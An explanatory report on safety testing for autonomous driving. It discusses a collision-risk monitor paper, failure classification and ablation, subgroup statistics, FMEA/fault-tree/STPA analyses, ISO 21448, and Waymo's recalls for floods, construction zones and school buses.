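*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskMonitor, a separate monitor that estimates collision risk without changing the planner. It uses the planner's internal features to predict whether the planned path will bring the car within 1 metre of another road user in the next three seconds. A second version also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to the car's path. Earlier methods, such as Philipp and Goehring's (2019), calculated collision risk from geometry and assumed Gaussian errors.

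On nuScenes, the second version had an AUROC between 90.3 and 90.8 for four end-to-end planners. It therefore ranks plans well, but a score of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean a 20 per cent risk. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, yet a planner with a 5 per cent braking threshold would not brake for a real risk of 20 per cent, because its score would be 0.02.

RiskMonitor's training makes its scores even less likely to be correct probabilities. Collisions are rare in the training data, so Xiong and colleagues combine all of them with subsets of the safe examples and use a training penalty that gives more weight to difficult cases. The share of the UniAD planner's plans that were dangerous also differed between tests, from 50 per cent in their simulator to 8 per cent on nuScenes. All else being equal, a score that correctly indicated a 50 per cent risk in the simulator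 would correspond to a risk of only about 8 per cent on nuScenes.

Good ranking was still enough to reduce collisions when the alarm triggered the brakes. In NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images of dangerous encounters, Xiong and colleagues ran UniAD 1,000 times with each alarm. These are the collision rates, with "simple rule" meaning an alarm that checks whether the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path:

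| Encounter | No alarm | Simple rule | RiskMonitor, features only | RiskMonitor with positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The researchers chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the share of dangerous plans flagged and the share of safe plans flagged, rather than deriving it from the harm of braking and of collision. Once applied, the brakes stayed on until the end of the run. Because every scenario was dangerous, the test couldn't measure the harm of needless braking. It also needs a control arm that brakes at the start of every run, to show how much of the improvement came from recognising danger rather than simply from stopping.

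Results on nuScenes suggest that the monitor would raise frequent false alarms. With one false alarm every two minutes, the second version detected 34 to 54 per cent of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. To detect 71 to 84 per cent, it needed a false alarm every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues say that these results don't establish that the monitor is ready for use.

### Full driving systems in changed conditions

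The RiskMonitor test is the closest of these experiments to a full driving system, because UniAD plans from camera images in closed loop. But it varied the alarm, not the calibration, and didn't compare clear weather with fog or darkness. The other studies used slow robots or supplied a vehicle's position with artificial noise added. None of the experiments measured how many collisions calibrated uncertainty would prevent when a camera-equipped car drives into fog.

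To answer that question, the tester can run the four arms in clear weather and again in fog, using corrections fitted only in clear weather. The calibrated arm may lose its advantage in fog. If its stated error of 0.3 metres is right on clear days and fog doubles the true error, its actual risk rises from 1 to 12 per cent, as in the overconfident example at the start. Beemelmanns and colleagues found errors of this kind on nuScenes, where every correction lost accuracy when the conditions changed. A fifth arm, corrected using separate drives in fog, would show how many of the additional collisions better calibration could prevent.

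Missed detections limit how many collisions any of these arms can avoid, because an undetected pedestrian has no stated error and the planner leaves no margin for them. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the car's path, and the car hits all of them. If the planner's risk for the other 95 per cent is 12 per cent, the total is about 17 per cent. Perfect calibration reduces that to 6 per cent, but no further. In Xiong and colleagues' open-loop tests of the four planners, 11 to 21 per cent of collisions involved an object that the planner hadn't detected. The tester should count these collisions separately in each arm, since only better detection, or a lower speed when visibility is poor, can prevent them.

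## Tracing failures to their causes and checking the repairs

After a collision in a test, the developer knows that something needs repair, but not what. A car that hits a cyclist may have failed to detect her, wrongly predicted that she would stop, or planned badly despite having correct information. To turn a single failure into a failure mode that someone can repair and retest, the tester has to find the stage where the failure began, then the condition that makes it recur.

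### Classifying the failure

The tester compares the perception output with an independent record of the encounter and assigns each error to a type. The limits here are examples:

| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missed | no detection matched the road user at any time |
| Late | the first lasting detection came more than 0.5 seconds after the road user became visible |
| Misclassified | the box was in the right place but had the wrong class |
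| Misplaced | the position was off by more than 1 metre, or the speed by more than 1 m/s |
| False | the system detected something that wasn't there |
| Lost | the track ended or switched to another road user while the first was still visible |

One encounter can involve several types of perception error. For example, before a collision the system may detect a motorcyclist late, classify him as a cyclist and then lose track of him for a second. The tester should record all three errors with their times, because the most obvious one may not have caused the collision.

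Detection delay is measured from the moment the road user becomes visible to the sensors. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If so, the detection was not late, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

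### Replacing one stage at a time

The tester then reruns the encounter in simulation, as with near misses, and replaces the output of one stage at a time with the truth. Suppose a car hits a cyclist who crosses its path at dusk:

| Output replaced with the truth | Result |
|---|---|
| none | hits her at 5 m/s |
| detections | hits her at 5 m/s |
| tracks | hits her at 4 m/s |
| predictions | stops 3 metres short |

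Each replacement removes the errors of that stage and of every stage before it. With true tracks, the predictor had the cyclist's exact position and speed, but the car still hit her. With true predictions, the car stopped, so the decisive error began in the predictor. If true detections had been enough to stop the car, the tester would have gone back to the raw sensor data. With 40 lidar points on the cyclist, the detector would be the likely cause, but with none, the tester would need to examine the sensor and the weather.

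The true detections should include only road users whom the sensors could have detected at that moment. If the tester also adds a child who is still hidden behind an SUV, the car will brake early and the tester will wrongly blame the detector.

Two errors in the same encounter can hide each other. Suppose the detector picks up a cyclist late and the planner also brakes too gently. Substituting true detections doesn't prevent the collision, and neither does substituting true predictions, so the tester may blame only the planner. After repairing the planner, the tester should rerun the encounter with the original detections. If the car still hits the cyclist, the late detection needs a repair too.

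Perfect input can also cause new failures, as it apparently did in the junction study by Xu and colleagues. If an end-to-end system has no separate outputs to replace, the tester can change only the input, for example by brightening the image or removing the fog. This shows what the system is sensitive to but not which part failed.

### From one failure to a failure mode

Next, the tester groups failures that began at the same stage and looks for a condition they share. The description of that condition should be precise enough for someone else to apply, such as "pedestrians more than 25 metres away on unlit roads".

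A condition that is common among failures may simply be common. Suppose 30 of 40 failures happened on wet roads. If 75 per cent of all encounters were on wet roads, this means nothing. If only 20 per cent were, the failure rate was 12 times as high on wet roads as on dry ones:

(0.75 / 0.20) / (0.25 / 0.80) = 12.

Even then, water may not be the cause. If most of the wet drives took place at night, darkness could explain the result. The tester therefore collects fresh encounters in which the two conditions vary separately:

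| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 failures in 60 | 3 failures in 60 |
| Night | 14 failures in 60 | 15 failures in 60 |

The failure rate is 24 per cent at night and 4 per cent by day, while wet roads make almost no difference. Training the detector on more daytime rain would therefore have done little to reduce failures.

### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

People tend to check the conditions they already suspect. A program can try every combination of labels, such as "child, dusk, partly hidden", and list those with the highest miss rates. If the data has no suitable labels, the program can group detections with similar internal features. A person then has to work out what the members of each group have in common, and sometimes they share nothing anyone can describe.

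Searching many groups for high miss rates produces false findings. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians under all conditions, and a program divides the data into 200 separate groups of 50 pedestrians. The average group has five misses, but by chance alone about five groups will have ten or more, enough to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The worst group will typically have 11 or 12 misses, an apparent miss rate of 22 to 24 per cent, even though the detector is no worse on that group than on any other.

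The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of groups. A group then needs at least 15 misses to count as a finding. This removes almost all false findings but also hides real ones. A group with a true miss rate of 25 per cent would reach 15 misses only about a quarter of the time.

It is usually better to treat the search results as suspicions to be tested. The tester takes the ten worst groups, writes down what defines each, and collects 200 new pedestrians who fit each description. A group with a true miss rate of 25 per cent would almost certainly stand out in the new data, while the miss rates of the false findings would fall back towards 10 per cent. As with any test set, the new pedestrians have to come from drives that were not used in the search.

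### Three analyses of a stopped school bus

Engineers also have methods for finding failures before they happen. One example involves a US school bus, which flashes red lights and extends a stop arm when it stops for children. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the parts of the system one by one. Engineers list how each part could fail and rate the severity, the frequency and the difficulty of noticing the fault in time, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three ratings to get a priority number:

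| Part | Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | glare hides the red lights | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Detector | outputs an ordinary bus | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Predictor | outputs that the bus is waiting for the car to move | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

The priority numbers are only a rough guide because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. A rare fatal fault rated 10 × 2 × 3 gets the same priority number, 60, as a nuisance rated 3 × 4 × 5. FMEA also considers one fault at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two faults combine.

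A fault tree starts at the other end, with the event to avoid. Here that is "the car passes the bus while its signals are on". Engineers work backwards through OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all the causes must occur together. Suppose there are three ways to reach the event:

- the car doesn't detect the signals (0.1 per cent of encounters)
- it detects them, but a driving rule makes it move off (0.2 per cent)
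- it asks a remote human for help (5 per cent) AND gets a wrong answer (2 per cent of requests), which together make 0.1 per cent

The total is about 0.4 per cent. The weak point is the multiplication in the last branch, because the overall human error rate of 2 per cent may not apply to these requests. The glare that triggered the request can also mislead the person looking at the car's camera images. If that person is wrong in 20 per cent of these cases, the branch rises to 1 per cent and the total to 1.3 per cent.

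System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for dangerous control actions, including those that occur when every part works as designed. Engineers draw a diagram of everything that controls the car, such as the planner and the remote staff, and the information each receives. For each control action, they then consider what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or too short. For braking at the bus, this gives four cases:

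- the car doesn't brake
- it brakes for a bus whose signals are off, and the car behind hits it
- it brakes too late
- it brakes in time but moves off too soon

Engineers then look for how each case could arise. The car might move off too soon because its software has a rule against blocking buses and wrongly predicts that this bus is about to leave. An FMEA might list the wrong prediction, but it could easily miss the rule, which is sensible in itself. STPA gives no probabilities, so engineers still need a fault tree or test data to decide which case matters most.

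### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than broken parts. For example, a rule against blocking buses is inadequately specified if it makes no exception for stop signals, and a detector performs inadequately if it misses the red lights.

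The first edition, from June 2022, is still current. According to ISO's foreword, it extended the standard to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025 and had a second edition at the working-draft stage by July 2026.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | area 1 | area 2 |
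| Unknown | area 4 | area 3 |

Developers reduce area 2 by repairing known failure modes or by keeping the car out of the conditions that cause them. They reduce area 3 by searching for new hazards in simulation, on tracks and in traffic. A newly discovered hazard moves from area 3 to area 2, so a growing list of known hazards can be a sign of good testing.

Testers can estimate how often new kinds of hazard will appear, even though they can't count the kinds they haven't seen. Suppose they have recorded 40 hazardous encounters of 15 kinds, six of which occurred only once. The chance that the next hazardous encounter is of a new kind is then about 6/40, or 15 per cent. This estimate, known as Good–Turing, assumes that the mix of driving conditions stays the same, so it would no longer hold if testing moved to a city with more floods or different school buses.

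### Which failure mode to repair first

The developer can rank known failure modes by the harm each is likely to cause:

harm = exposure × failure probability × severity.

In this invented example, exposure is the number of encounters per million kilometres, and severity is the chance that a failure causes a serious injury:

| Failure mode | Exposure | Failure probability | Failures per million km | Severity | Serious injuries per million km |
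|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a harmless plastic bag | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Detects an opening car door late | 500 | 1% | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Misses a pedestrian on an unlit road | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 40% | 0.08 |

The car brakes for plastic bags 500 times as often as it misses a pedestrian on an unlit road, but missing pedestrians causes eight times as many serious injuries. Passengers would mostly complain about the braking, so a developer who prioritized repairs by complaints would fix the less dangerous fault first.

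The estimate for the rarest mode is usually the least certain. If the 5 per cent came from one failure in 20 track runs, the true probability could be between about 0.1 and 25 per cent. The harm would be between 0.002 and 0.4 serious injuries per million kilometres, so this mode could rank last in the table or far above the others. More track runs with pedestrians on unlit roads would narrow the range enough to rank it.

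### Waymo's recall for flooded roads

Waymo left the field for the cause empty in its filings for three recalls, so any explanation has to come from its descriptions of the defects and events. The Austrian magazine trend reported in June 2026 that earlier recalls, in the previous two years, involved towed vehicles and pole-like obstacles. Waymo owns the affected cars and updates them itself.

The failure behind each recall could be in perception (the car didn't detect the water, cones or lights), in interpretation (it detected them but didn't interpret them correctly), or in the driving rule (it interpreted them correctly but took the wrong action).

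On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, Waymo states that the car detected potentially untraversable water and drove on at reduced speed. Some news reports wrongly gave the car's speed as 40 mph, which was the speed limit. The recall covers 3,791 cars.

The car detected water, so perception did not fail completely. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads, which suggests a fault in the driving rule. But the filing doesn't give the car's depth estimate, its confidence or the distance at which it detected the water. If the car judged half a metre of water to be 10 centimetres deep, the failure may have come from that estimate rather than the driving rule.

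The first remedy changed neither. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a higher flood risk while it worked on a final remedy. This narrows the operational design domain, and it helps only if Waymo knows where floods are likely. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company paused its service in six cities in May after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. It is unclear whether the new limits were meant to cover the roads those cars were on. Transport Topics quotes Waymo as saying it was working on more software safeguards and refining its operations during intense rain.

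### Construction zones

The construction-zone recall followed two groups of events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction.

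In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the signs. The detector could have missed them (perception), or the system could have detected them but not worked out that the ramp was closed (interpretation). For the Bay Area, Waymo writes that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the driving rule, the recognition or both could have failed.

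The remedy doesn't help to separate them, because the new software improves recognition, gives construction zones higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. If the cars now stay out of these zones, any of the three changes could be responsible. Waymo could find out by replaying the 13 events with one change at a time, but the filing reports no such test.

The Bay Area events also show why a repair needs testing on new variants. Measures for planned closures with signs might not help a car already on the motorway that comes to a line of cones. Waymo began updating the 3,871 affected cars on 16 June and resumed motorway trips on 25 June.

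### School buses

The school-bus recall has the most detailed explanation, and Waymo's account changed. After a car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus in September 2025, the company said that the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, which would be a failure of perception. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, recorded in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

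Waymo gives a different cause in the recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off before its signals ended. Waymo's software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

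On this account, the car perceived the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do, and the driving rule turned that error into a violation. Either a correct prediction or a rule that gave priority to the stop signals would have kept the car in place, so the wrong prediction and the rule belong under an AND gate in the fault tree. Waymo repaired the rule. In the terms of ISO 21448, the hazard was unknown until October 2025, when Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour while analysing a rise in such events.

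Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Its chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

### Violations after the school-bus repair

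*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers, reports that the school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some cars may not have had the repair until 17 November, so the five later violations don't prove that it failed.

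Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December, the district provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. Its transport director said that some cars had not stopped at all, which doesn't fit the fault in the recall filing well. The update may not have covered those cases. Waymo designed it for cars that slowed or stopped and then continued, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

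At least one later violation involved a different error, a remote agent's misinterpretation of the scene. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car followed that answer and drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. The report doesn't include the output of the car's perception software, so it is unclear whether the car had detected the signals. NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

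On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

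Both facts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. Suppose a fleet has 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before a repair and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. The weekly rate has halved, but 60 per cent of the violations came after the repair. NHTSA's finding that most violations came after the repair therefore shows that they continued, but not whether they became rarer. Waymo's lack of citations is encouraging, but it covers the summer holidays, and a violation may not lead to a citation if no camera or police officer is nearby.

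A fair comparison with human drivers also requires missing data on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. According to Blad, Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide.

### Testing a repair

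These cases show what a test of a repair has to contain. It starts with the original failures, adds new variants and checks whether the repair has caused new faults:

| Repair | Original cases | New variants | Possible new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | the San Antonio approach | other depths, darkness, water left after the rain has stopped | emergency stops for shallow puddles |
| Construction zones | the six Phoenix and seven Bay Area entries | missing signs, fallen cones, lanes that closed an hour ago | sudden slowing for a single stray cone |
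| School buses | every recorded violation | signals visible only from one side, other drivers passing, a wrong remote answer | waiting after the signals end, blocking an ambulance |

The tester should first rerun the original cases with the old software. If the old version doesn't fail in the replay, the new version's success isn't evidence that the repair worked. Some failures occur only intermittently. If the old software fails in 30 per cent of replays, it has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single run but only about a 3 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. Ten clean runs with the new software are therefore reasonable evidence that the repair had an effect on that case.

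The tester should create new variants that change both the scene and how the failure arose. The school-bus test in December used buses of several makes, but if a car passes a bus because remote staff gave it a wrong answer, the test needs to include the remote staff. The developer should not see all the variants in advance, for the same reason that testers keep some novel objects secret.

A short test also can't rule out a rare fault. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 independent encounters with no failures, by the 3/*n* rule.

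Testers should check whether a repair has brought back the problems the old behaviour was meant to prevent. Waymo's rule against blocking priority vehicles, for example, was meant to prevent incidents like one in March 2026, when, the Dallas Observer reports, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin. A repair that makes cars wait longer at school buses should therefore also be tested with ambulances and fire engines. The tester also reruns the clear-weather baseline after every release, not just after repairs. The school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed its predictor, so a test that scored only prediction accuracy might have missed it. Tests of whole encounters with stopped buses would have been more likely to catch it.

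After release, the tester monitors failures per encounter and records which software version each car is running. During a rollout like the one in November 2025, the tester can then tell whether a violation came from the old version or the new one. As with near misses, the tester should also count failures using an independent source, such as the cameras on the buses.

The developer should decide in advance how long to monitor the repair and how many failures would end the trial. Before the repair, Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two school weeks would pass without a violation only 5 per cent of the time, so two clean weeks after the repair would suggest an improvement. To show with the same confidence that violations had fallen by at least 90 per cent, the district would need about 20 clean school weeks with the same number of Waymo cars on its roads.
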